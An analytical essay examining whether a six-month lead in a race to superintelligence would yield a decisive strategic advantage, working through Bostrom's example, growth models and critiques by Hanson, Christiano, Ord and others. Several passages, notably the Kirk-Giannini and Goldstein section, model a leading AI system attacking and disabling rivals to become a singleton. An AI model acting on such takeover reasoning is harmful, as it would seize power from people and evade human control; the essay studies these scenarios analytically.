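# Would a six-month lead decide a race to superintelligence?

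## Bostrom's six-month lead and how its dates work out

Superintelligence usually means a machine intellect that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. If someone builds one, a single company or government might end up far ahead of everyone else, or several might arrive at about the same time. Who would hold power afterwards depends partly on the leader's head start and partly on how quickly AI improves in the last stages of the race. A six-month lead is small if the remaining work takes thirty years but very large if it takes thirty days.

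The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the question in *Superintelligence* (2014). Chapter 4 covers how long the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence would take, and chapter 5 covers whether the first project to complete it could dictate the future. On pages 82 and 83, Bostrom combines the two topics in a one-paragraph numerical example, in which two projects run six months apart and the first ends up able to dominate the second. The arithmetic is only subtraction, but the example relies on several terms that Bostrom defines earlier.

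### The milestones

Bostrom draws a curve of the capability of the most advanced AI system over time and marks several levels on it. The lowest is the human baseline, the capability of a representative adult who can use the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. He fixes this baseline as of 2014, so later improvements in people or their tools do not change it. A takeoff begins when a machine reaches the human baseline and ends when one reaches strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellectual capability of present-day humanity. The takeoff's length is separate from its date, so someone could believe that human-level AI is a century away and still expect the takeoff, once begun, to last a week.

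The crossover comes somewhere between the two ends, when the system starts to contribute more to its own improvement than its project and the rest of the world combined. Bostrom calls the effort that goes into improving a system "optimization power". Before the crossover, most of it comes from the project's own engineers and from whatever outside research the project can use.

The crossover is a demanding condition. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace restates it as the point at which a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. Grace then imagines that Google makes its search engine 10% faster. Google's employees spend perhaps a couple of minutes a day on searches, or about 0.5% of their working hours, so the improvement saves the company 0.05% of its working time, and the next improvement arrives sooner by about that much. This feedback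 is far too weak to matter. If Google's products also organized its employees' thoughts, fed them and drove them to work, a 10% improvement in everything at once might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and Google would then have reached the crossover, on Grace's account. By this standard, an AI system that greatly helps its developers may still be some way short of it.

The milestones are also less exact than calendar dates suggest. In a note to chapter 4, Bostrom allows that the crossover may be a period rather than an exact moment, with the system overtaking the outside researchers at more and more of the tasks involved in improving it. That period could easily last three months, which is as long as the margin in his example.

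A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other advantages are great enough to make complete world domination possible. It might or might not use that advantage to suppress its rivals and form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or a dominant AI.

### Fast, slow and medium takeoffs

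Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, which leaves people almost no time to do anything they have not prepared in advance. A slow one takes decades or centuries, long enough to negotiate treaties and train new experts. A medium one takes months or years, so governments could use the institutions and security systems they already had but could not build new ones in time. Bostrom thinks a slow takeoff is possible but less likely than a fast or medium one.

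Bostrom estimates the number of serious contenders by comparing these durations with the usual gap between rival projects. He puts that gap at a few months to a few years, judging mainly from twentieth-century weapons and space programs. If the takeoff lasts days and the nearest rival is months behind, the leader will almost certainly finish before the rival starts. If the takeoff lasts decades, a rival a year or two behind goes through nearly all of it alongside the leader. Several projects then become vastly more capable, and none is ever far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. A medium takeoff lasts about as long as the gap between projects, so either one project could finish alone or several could advance together.

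These verdicts depend on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the lead, and the labels are only shorthand for that comparison. A two-month takeoff is medium on Bostrom's scale, but a project with a six-month lead would finish it before its nearest rival started. If two projects were one day apart, their takeoffs would overlap even if each lasted only a week.

The takeoff in Bostrom's example lasts one year, and he presents it as a medium takeoff. People often call it fast because common usage has drifted from his definitions. The LessWrong entry *AI takeoff* defines a "hard" takeoff, in which AI rapidly gains power beyond human control, as one lasting minutes, days or months, which overlaps with Bostrom's medium range. Other writers use "slow" to mean smooth. In *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Scott Alexander discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being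 able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander used to call this kind of forecast a slow takeoff, but he now accepts that the name was wrong, since progress can be both gradual and fast, like skiing down Mount Everest. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* also objects to the term and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" for the shape of the curve, leaving duration as a separate question.

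The confusion can lead people to misjudge the example. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, notes that few people believe a single AI project will dictate the future, often because they doubt that one project could become more capable than the rest of the world in less than a month. That doubt is reasonable for a fast takeoff, but it doesn't refute the six-month example, in which the leader has a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence and three months for the steepest part.

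### The two projects, month by month

Before giving the example, Bostrom argues that what matters is how many projects finish takeoff so close together in capability that none can dominate. Counting the projects in takeoff at the same moment is not enough, because two might overlap for months and still finish with very unequal capabilities.

Bostrom supposes that a project needs one year to get from the human baseline to strong superintelligence, and that the leader reaches the baseline six months before its nearest rival. A project reaches the crossover after nine months and strong superintelligence three months later. The dates below count from the month in which the leader reaches the human baseline.

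| Milestone | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Crossover | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| Strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 |

The two takeoffs overlap from month 6 to month 12, half of the leader's year-long takeoff. When the leader finishes at month 12, the follower is only where the leader was at month 6. It is past human level but still depends mainly on human researchers for its progress, and it is three months short of its own crossover. The two projects are therefore less evenly matched than the overlap suggests. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and the opportunity to make its control permanent by disabling the competing projects.

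Bostrom presents this kind of scenario as a serious possibility rather than a forecast. He concludes only that the leading project has a better chance of dominating than the length of the takeoff alone would suggest. He makes the last stretch so short because a system past the crossover uses each gain in ability to help produce the next one, but he assumes the three-month figure for the sake of the example.

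### The general rule

Other numbers can replace Bostrom's. Let *L* be the time lead, meaning how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Let *a* be the time from the human baseline to the crossover, and *b* the time from the crossover to strong superintelligence. The leader finishes at month *a* + *b*. The follower starts at month *L* and reaches its crossover at month *L* + *a*. The leader's margin is the second date minus the first:

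(*L* + *a*) − (*a* + *b*) = *L* − *b*

The leader therefore finishes *L* minus *b* months before the follower's crossover. This gap depends only on the lead and the length of the final stretch, because the earlier stretch delays both projects by the same amount. If Bostrom's nine months were instead two months or five years, the leader would still finish three months before the follower's crossover.

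The table below keeps the lead at six months and varies the final stretch. The whole takeoff still lasts a year in the first three rows, but in the last row it lasts two months, split evenly.

| Baseline to crossover (*a*) | Crossover to superintelligence (*b*) | Leader finishes | Follower's crossover | Margin (*L* − *b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
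| 6 months | 6 months | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| 5 months | 7 months | Month 12 | Month 11 | Minus 1 month |
| 1 month | 1 month | Month 2 | Month 7 | 5 months |

If the final stretch lasts six months, the follower reaches its crossover just as the leader finishes. If it lasts seven, the follower has by then been improving mainly by its own efforts for a month, and Bostrom's reason for expecting domination no longer applies. In the two-month takeoff, the leader is alone throughout, finishing in month 2, four months before the follower reaches the human baseline. The leader finishes before the follower reaches that baseline whenever *a* and *b* add up to less than *L*.

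There are thus three possibilities. If the lead is longer than the whole takeoff, the projects never overlap. If the lead is shorter than the final stretch, the follower passes its crossover before the leader finishes. If the lead is between these two lengths, the projects overlap, but the leader finishes before the follower reaches its crossover. Bostrom's example illustrates this third case, which, with his durations of nine and three months, covers any lead of more than three months and less than twelve.

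The margin is sensitive to small errors. Nobody has observed a crossover, and an estimate of three months for what follows could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If it takes six months, the margin disappears. Passing through zero need not change much, though. A follower one month past its crossover is still six months behind a strong superintelligence, and the difference in capability may be almost as great as it was with a one-month margin in the leader's favor. The rule gives the follower's position on its path, but how much weaker the follower would be depends on the shape of the growth curve, which can't be worked out from the dates alone.

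However the year is divided, the follower always reaches strong superintelligence *L* months after the leader, which is month 18 in Bostrom's case. The leader is therefore the only strong superintelligence for six months, and the length of the final stretch determines how far along the follower is during that time. In Bostrom's version, the follower is still short of its crossover for the first three months and improves itself rapidly for the other three. If the leader did nothing with its six months, it would then have an equal.

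### The cyclists on the hill

Bostrom introduces the example by describing two cyclists on a steep hill, one some distance behind the other. The gap stays modest while both are climbing. It grows when the first rider passes the top and speeds up downhill, even though the second is climbing as well as before.

Suppose the second rider is 60 seconds behind and both climb at 3 meters per second, so they are 180 meters apart. The descent is 450 meters long and takes each rider 30 seconds. When the first rider reaches the bottom, the second still has 30 seconds, or 90 meters, left to climb. The second rider is still 60 seconds behind, but the distance between them has tripled to 540 meters.

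The time between the riders represents the time lead, and the distance between them represents the capability gap, which is how much more capable the leader is at a given moment. A constant time lead can produce a growing capability gap whenever progress speeds up. The top of the hill represents the crossover, and the bottom represents strong superintelligence. The first rider reaches the bottom before the second reaches the top because the descent takes less time than the 60 seconds between them, which corresponds to *b* being smaller than *L*. The length of the climb does not affect this result.

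The gap also shrinks again. If the road is flat at the bottom and both riders return to 3 meters per second, they will be 180 meters apart again once the second has come down. Bostrom expects an AI system's growth to slow similarly, at the latest when it approaches the physical limits of information processing. So the leader's great advantage in capability may be temporary, and in Bostrom's account it becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop the other projects.

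### What the example takes for granted

The subtraction is correct, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of Bostrom's assumptions. The most obvious candidate is the assumption that the two projects follow identical paths. Each takes nine months to reach its crossover and three more to finish, so the lead stays at six months throughout. If the follower needed six months instead of nine, it would reach its crossover at month 12, just as the leader finished, and the margin would be gone. The margin would also disappear if the leader stopped for three months to test its system. A follower with an inferior technical approach, however, might fall further back, and Bostrom remarks that a rival could need many months to switch to a better method even if it watched the leader closely.

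The lead that counts is the one that remains at the crossover. In the example, the leader is six months ahead at the human baseline and must keep most of that lead through nine more months of work. If the lead shrank to four months, the leader would finish one month before the follower reached its own crossover. If it shrank to less than three, the follower would reach its crossover before the leader finished.

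The lead could shrink if the follower copied the leader, but the example includes no copying. Bostrom discusses imitation a few pages earlier as something that slows leaders and helps those behind, but he does not apply it to the two projects here. Leaving it out is slightly at odds with his definition of the crossover. Until a project reaches that point, most of its progress comes from human work, including outside research that it can appropriate. The follower is in this phase from month 6 to month 15, when the leader's methods, whether published or leaked, would be among the most useful outside research it could get. Theft would have a more abrupt effect. A seed AI, the early system from which the takeoff starts, is software, and Bostrom points out in a note that a thief could carry it off on a portable memory device.

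Bostrom's scenario also assumes that for twelve months no government seizes the leading project and no rival sabotages it. Yet when he describes medium takeoffs in general, he expects that a state that saw one beginning could nationalize the project or shut it down. A year is enough time for that if someone notices the takeoff, though he thinks a project might keep it secret. Interference could also help the leader if it could hold back its rivals before it finished, because its lead would grow, and so would the margin.

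The last assumption is that a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it has a strong superintelligence before its nearest rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom's dates cannot show that this is true. Grace points out that even an AI far more capable than the rest of humanity might give nobody such an advantage, because different parties could control different copies of it. She adds that new technologies usually end up distributed this way. For Bostrom's conclusion to hold, the leading system must act as a single unit on behalf of one project and have the practical means to disable its competitors. It must also do this quickly, because the follower reaches its crossover in three months and a second strong superintelligence exists in six.

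## The case that fast growth turns a short lead into a large gap

The more steeply capability rises near the end of the race, the further behind the follower would be when the leader finishes. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the rise would probably be steep, because once an AI system did most of the work of improving itself, each improvement would add to the effort going into the next.

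### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom writes the speed of progress as a fraction:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is effort weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress is fast if a lot of skilled effort goes into a system or if the system is easy to improve. Bostrom regards the equation as qualitative, since he has no units for intelligence, effort or difficulty.

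At the crossover, the system becomes the main source of the effort to improve it. If an AI system does 1% of the work of improving itself, and its contribution grows in proportion to its capability, doubling its capability raises the total effort by only 1%. If it does 90% of the work, the same doubling raises the total by 90%. After the crossover, the pace of improvement therefore depends mainly on how capable the system already is, whereas before it depended mainly on how many people and computers the project could attract.

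Bostrom also gives reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. A program that already works can run faster or in more copies on more computers, and he estimates that a million dollars would scale up a system that fits on a personal computer by a factor of thousands. A system could also gain knowledge quickly by reading. If it understood text like a ten-year-old but read at machine speed, it could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Finally, a project might have everything ready except one key insight, and then jump ahead when someone found it.

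The hardware and content arguments look weaker now. A comment under *Superintelligence 6* objects that a project would probably have used up these easy gains on its way to human level, because buying more computers and reading the internet don't require human-level intelligence. Developers have since done much as it predicted and trained language models on a large part of the public internet, using very large clusters of chips. Bostrom allows that the first human-level system might need expensive supercomputers, which would be hard to scale up cheaply. His case therefore depends mostly on effort growing after the crossover and on software remaining fairly easy to improve.

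### Constant and falling recalcitrance

In Box 4, a boxed passage in the same chapter, Bostrom works through two cases. In the simpler one, recalcitrance is a constant, *k*, and the system does all the work on itself, so the effort equals its intelligence, *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Bostrom thinks that time could be as short as seconds if the gains came from software or hardware already in place, but longer if they required new computers or factories.

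In the other case, recalcitrance falls as capability rises. Bostrom begins before the crossover, with a constant outside effort, *c*, and a system whose capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if the system gets easier to improve in proportion to its capability. Recalcitrance must then be 1/*I*:

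d*I*/d*t* = *c* / (1/*I*) = *cI*

At the crossover, the system's own effort equals the outside effort. Bostrom adds the two and lets recalcitrance go on falling in the same way:

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) / (1/*I*) = (*c* + *I*)*I*

At the crossover, total effort is twice the outside effort alone, so capability is growing at a rate that would double it in nine months. Because effort keeps rising, the doubling takes only 7.5 months, and the next two take 4.7 and 2.7 months. Capability grows hyperbolically, increasing a thousandfold by just before month 18, when the formula gives infinity. Bostrom expects physical limits to slow the system's growth before capability becomes infinite.

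The hyperbolic case assumes that computing improved exponentially under constant effort, which would mean it was getting easier to improve. But the semiconductor industry increased its investment over the same decades. If effort had also doubled every 18 months, the record would fit constant recalcitrance just as well, and growth after the crossover would be exponential. Bostrom concedes in a note that inputs rose and that hardware progress per unit of effort was slower than a doubling every 18 months, though he thinks the 18-month figure may be plausible once software is included. He presents both curves as illustrations.

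### A follower six months behind

Box 4 describes only one project. The figures in this part are calculated from Bostrom's formulas, not taken from his book. They add a second project that repeats the leader's path exactly six months later.

If the follower stays six months behind, the leader's capability is 2^*n* times the follower's, where *n* is the number of times the leader's capability has doubled in the past six months. Under steady exponential growth, this ratio stays constant at 2^(6/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time in months.

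| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|
| 18 months | 1.26 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

A six-month lead can therefore mean about a quarter more capability or 64 times as much, depending on the doubling time. Suppose capability doubles every 18 months before the crossover and every month after it. The ratio between leader and follower would climb from 1.26 to 64 in the six months before the follower also reached the crossover. It would then stay at 64, even though both systems were still improving very quickly.

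The next table shows Box 4's hyperbolic case, which follows a different pattern. Capability is 1 at the crossover, and time is in months from the leader's crossover.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 8 |
| Just before 18 | 1,000 | 3.8 | 260 |

The leader's advantage is modest for the first year. Most of the gap appears in the last month, when the leader grows from 25 to 1,000 times its crossover level while the follower grows by less than a fifth.

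If a thousandfold gain counts as strong superintelligence, the stretch after the crossover lasts about 18 months here, compared with three months in the worked example. The margin *L* − *b* is then 6 − 18 = −12 months. The follower passes its own crossover and improves itself for a year before the leader finishes, so the lead fails the test Bostrom applies in that example. Yet the leader still finishes about 260 times as capable as the follower, because most of the gains from hyperbolic growth come near the end.

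For the final stretch in Box 4 to last three months, as in the worked example, capability would have to double every three months before the crossover instead of every 18 months. When the leader finished, the follower would then be at half its crossover level, and the leader would be about 2,000 times as capable as the follower.

The advantage in the original Box 4 would also last for most of the six months. If the leader stopped improving once it had grown a thousandfold, it would still be about 120 times as capable as the follower three months later, and 39 times as capable a month before the follower caught up.

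These results follow from a general rule. With a fixed six-month lead, the ratio between leader and follower widens only while the leader's percentage growth rate is higher than it was six months earlier. If the rate is steady, the ratio stays constant, though a high rate makes it large. If the rate falls, the ratio narrows.

### How much acceleration the argument needs

Under this rule, if a system does nearly all the work of improving itself, the leader's relative advantage depends on how recalcitrance changes as capability rises. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows if recalcitrance falls, stays the same if it is constant, and shrinks if it rises.

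In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) considers a case in which recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, rises linearly with intelligence, as does the effort put into improving it. Difficulty might rise this way because a system makes the easy discoveries first and then has to search longer for each new one. The two increases eventually cancel out, and intelligence rises by about the same amount each month. A follower six months behind would then trail by a fixed amount, which would matter less and less as both systems improved. If each system gained one unit a month from zero, the leader would have twice the follower's capability after a year but only 1.11 times after five years.

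Bostrom does discuss diminishing returns, although Benthall writes that he does not mention the possibility. Bostrom argues that a takeoff could still be fast if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as effort grew quickly enough, but neither case in Box 4 includes rising recalcitrance. Benthall adds that a system can't become better than perfectly accurate at calculating what its data imply, and that it can't calculate faster than its hardware allows. These limits are real, but Benthall does not establish how far below them a human-level system would start. A project in a race could also buy more hardware and gather more data.

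Recent models approach the same question through the economics of research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the growth rate of software quality, *A*, is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which in Bostrom's terms means that recalcitrance falls as the software improves. Well after the crossover in Box 4, the exponent is 1, and the growth rate increases tenfold after 3.3 doublings of capability. A worked figure in the 2026 paper uses an exponent of 0.39, for which the same speedup takes about 8.5 doublings, or a roughly 360-fold improvement. Even this much slower acceleration could change what a lead is worth. If the doubling time fell from 18 months to 1.8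 and stayed there for half a year, a six-month lead would go from a 1.26-fold advantage in capability to about a tenfold one.

Whether λ exceeds β is an empirical question. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives about a 50% chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration.

Another difficulty with hyperbolic growth is that each round of improvement takes time, as the philosopher Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The equations in Box 4 treat improvement as continuous, but in practice a system has to design a successor, and someone has to train and test it before it can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He proves that capability can reach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite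 period. If the generation time cannot fall below some positive minimum, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gain in each round.

The gap can also widen under growth that accelerates forever without becoming infinite. Ord gives the example of growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months. Under his formula for this pattern, a leader that started six months early would be about 6 times as capable as the follower when the follower began, and about 220 times as capable six months later. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and he counts this among its dangers because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

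A minimum generation time limits how large the gap can become. Forethought estimates that training a new state-of-the-art model takes about three months, so a six-month lead would be two generations. The leader would be four times as capable as the follower if each generation doubled capability, and 100 times as capable if each brought a tenfold gain. In Box 4, the doubling time falls to three months about 13 months after the crossover. If it stopped falling there, the thousandfold gain would take about three years from the crossover instead of 18 months, and the leader would then be only four times as capable as the follower.

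The ratio of 260 is thus the least reliable result in Box 4, because it depends on more than five doublings in the final month. Forethought notes that the delays might get shorter as AI speeds up the work, and that improvements made after the main training run already take much less than three months. Shorter delays would allow gaps well above fourfold, but probably not growth as fast as in the last weeks of Box 4's curve.

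Ord considers it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI took over the research and shortened each cycle, settle into a faster exponential once the cycles could get no shorter, and level off near some ceiling. If two projects followed this path six months apart, the ratio between them would rise, hold steady and then fall. The leader's best opportunity would come after its growth stopped accelerating and before the follower reached the same ceiling.

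### Later versions of the argument

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first project to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Supporters of this doctrine expect that once AI can do most AI research, even a small lead will become impossible to overcome. As examples, the paper cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, and a prediction in an Anthropic pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

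According to the doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues summarize it, exponential progress means that any gap can only grow, and at an ever faster pace. This is true of the absolute difference in capability. If the leader goes from 4 to 8 while the follower goes from 2 to 4, the difference doubles from 2 to 4. But the ratio remains 2, and the follower is no further behind in time. Steady exponential growth preserves a lead without making it insurmountable, so the doctrine holds only if the growth rate itself rises or the leader uses its advantage to hold others back.

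Whether to compare systems by ratio or by difference also depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but exponentially when strength is measured as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This is because a constant difference in Elo corresponds to a constant ratio of those odds. Neither scale determines how large a gap one project would need to defeat another, which depends on what each system can do in practice.

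Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known recent claim about short leads in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a lead of a year or more on superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. He is more cautious about shorter leads, writing that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

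Aschenbrenner's premise comes from another essay in the series, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. He expects hundreds of millions of AI researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress, at least a 100,000-fold improvement, into a year or less. A six-month lead would be a 1.8-fold advantage in algorithmic efficiency if that improvement were spread evenly over ten years, but about a 320-fold advantage if it were spread evenly over one. Even a two-month lead would then be nearly a 7-fold advantage. These figures cover algorithms alone, and a 320-fold gain in efficiency need not make a system 320 times as good at any particular task. But they show why Aschenbrenner can treat months as important without assuming anything like Box 4's final month.

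A smaller speedup would still matter. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI research runs ten times as fast, fitting a decade of progress into a year. At that pace, a project six months behind would lack progress that used to take five years.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models a race between a leader and a follower in which progress accelerates. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes 15 months to get halfway and only three more to reach 1. At the start, a follower six months behind trails by 0.06. If it repeated the leader's path, it would be at about 0.29 when the leader reached 1, a gap of 0.71, or about twelve times the initial one. This calculation leaves out the model's assumption that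 the follower also learns from the leader, and Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, not as estimates.

Aschenbrenner also thinks the leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make its systems safe, which would shrink its lead. A project with a two-year lead could pause and stay ahead, but one with a six-month lead would use up all of it, and one with a two-month lead would probably not dare to pause. Rapid growth makes each month more valuable, so the leader has a stronger reason not to stop.

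### When a lag leaves one system in control

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein focus on timing instead of growth. They ask when a race would end with one dominant AI system and when it would leave several. In their basic model, the leading system attacks as soon as it can, and the next one prepares a defense. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has no defense ready. Takeoff ends when a system acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defense, which might happen well before it is superintelligent.

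The leader can attack after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The follower is protected after the lag, its own takeoff time and its defense time. Both systems take equally long over takeoff, so that term cancels, and the leader prevails if

attack time < lag + defense time

With a six-month lag, the leader has six months to disable its rival, plus however long the rival needs to prepare a defense. That window doesn't depend on the length of the final stretch, which decided the result in Bostrom's worked example. By this test, the leader in Box 4 could still win if it could carry out an attack in that time.

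Growth matters indirectly, because a more capable attacker needs less time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein account for differences in capability through the attack and defense times, but they do not derive those times from a growth curve. In one of their examples, someone expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defense to take about half as long as an attack. With the probabilities they assign to that view, the chance of a single dominant system is at least 92%. If instead the lag averages 15 units of time, an attack 30 and a defense 3, with modest uncertainty about each, the chance is about 0.3%. Nobody has measured the lag, the attack time or the defense time for systems of this kind. Whether a leader could disable a rival within months depends on practical matters such as weapons, computer networks and human defenses.

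Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each system weigh the likely payoff before it acts. They conclude that a leader confident of its lead would usually attack, unless failure carried a heavy penalty. A system unsure whether it was ahead would have more reason to defend itself, because a stronger rival might be about to strike. More competitors would also make domination harder, because the gaps between neighboring projects would tend to be shorter and the leader would have to divide its resources among several attacks and finish each before that rival's defense was ready.

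## The case that one project could not outgrow the rest of the world

In Bostrom's book, an AI system improves faster once it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Some critics doubt that a single project would get that far, because it would first have to outpace the rest of the world, working on the same problems with similar tools. Their objections apply mainly to the first nine months of Bostrom's example, when the leader has passed human level but still relies on others for most of its progress.

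### Feedback outside the project

The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection in a 2014 review of *Superintelligence*. He expects machines to eventually do almost every mental task better than people, and he accepts that this could greatly speed up the world economy. But he doubts there would be a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than a single well-equipped person to being able to take over the world. He asks what could let one small group improve so much faster than all the others put together, since everyone else is already innovating as fast as they can. If better software makes it easier to write even better software, programmers outside the project benefit almost as much as those inside it, so the project gains little ground.

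Hanson doubts that one project could outgrow the rest of the world in weeks, but the leader in Bostrom's example has a year, so this objection only partly applies. Hanson's question about feedback applies at any speed.

This argument rests on Hanson's view of intelligence. He uses the word to mean average ability across many mental tasks, and he thinks a mind performs those tasks by combining many specialized parts, or modules. Evolution gave the human brain many well-tuned modules. Programmers have built libraries of software modules over seventy years, often by reworking an old one for a slightly different use. A system that innovated far better than the rest of the world would need far better versions of thousands of modules, and Hanson considers that too much work for a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets. He doesn't expect a clever overall design to avoid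 this work. In a passage that Grace quotes, he recalls that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another.

Language models have weakened part of this account. One training method now produces a single model that can write programs, translate and answer medical questions, and a better model usually improves at many of these tasks together. Hanson also guessed that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks far too long. But broad improvement doesn't favor any one project, because the basic training method is public and several companies each get broad gains from their own versions of it.

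Hanson adds that a team normally sells access to its improvements and spends the income on further work. A project that keeps its improvements secret stops others from building on them, but it also gives up that income. This trade-off is milder for AI companies than for most inventors, because they can sell the use of a model over the internet without handing over the model itself. They can also use a newer model for their own research before offering it to customers.

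A company can keep only some of the feedback to itself, though. Forethought distinguishes the software loop, in which AI designs better AI software, from loops that involve other parts of AI development, such as chipmaking. The software loop could run entirely inside one company, but better chips usually come from suppliers that also sell to its rivals.

### The precedent of Engelbart's team

Hanson had argued about this in 2008 with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a series of blog posts that became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities through self-improvement. Hanson opens with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements secret and uses each round of better tools to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most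 industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knows of is that of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools and use them to rapidly build better ones. His team had an early lead in a powerful technology, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years before most people had heard of them. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, and its members never seem to have become radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concludes that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubts that seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

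According to Hanson, the best competitor's lead tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small if competitors can see one another's work, share technical standards or buy inputs from one another. Early life on Earth left no trace of any rival form, whereas farming and industry spread much more evenly. Hanson attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases.

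Yudkowsky agrees with the list but adds "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thinks recursivity and the advantage from past wins together explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replies that he doesn't see why AI systems would build on past wins any more than human teams with tools do.

Engelbart's case shows that a feedback loop can be real but too weak to matter. It tells us less about an AI system that does the research itself. A better text editor saves an engineer some typing, but she still has to think of the next improvement at the usual speed. If software did the thinking as well, much more of each gain would feed into the next one. Yudkowsky's point therefore seems to be a strong argument for fast progress. But if the other projects had comparable software, it would not show that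 one project would pull away, and a rival six months behind would have software only six months older.

### How large a gain would one team need?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, writes in a guest section of Grace's reading-group post on chapter 5 that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through one country or coalition. He argues that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the world, which he calls conceivable but unlikely.

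A billion dollars times 10,000 is $10 trillion. World output in 2014 was roughly $80 trillion a year, so the team would have produced about an eighth as much as the world did. Matching the world would have taken an 80,000-fold gain, so Christiano's figure is too low by a factor of about eight for the claim it supports. He acknowledges in the comments that a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with only a modest fraction of total output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

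A larger budget reduces the gain a project needs. The table below uses rounded 2024 figures of about $110 trillion for world output and $2.7 trillion for world military spending. It assumes that a project's output before any gain is worth as much as its budget.

| Yearly budget | Gain needed to match military spending | Gain needed to match world output |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2,700-fold | 110,000-fold |
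| $10 billion | 270-fold | 11,000-fold |
| $100 billion | 27-fold | 1,100-fold |

Only improvements that the rest of the world lacks count toward the leader's advantage. Suppose the rest of the world gets the leader's technology after six months. To gain a 10,000-fold advantage, the leader would have to double its productivity about every two weeks. A project that spent $100 billion a year and aimed only to match the world's militaries would have to double its productivity about every five and a half weeks. That is still extraordinarily fast, but a much weaker requirement than Christiano's.

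Christiano also expects the inventors to sell. A technology is more useful when more people can apply it, so a small group normally earns more by selling or leasing it than by keeping it. In a war, the risk of strengthening an enemy may outweigh the profit, but he expects allies to share technology until at most a handful of factions remain. Grace remarks that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it to try to seize power, even though it might have looked like a good way to speed up further invention. She thinks circumstances will probably make either selling or hoarding clearly better for a project.

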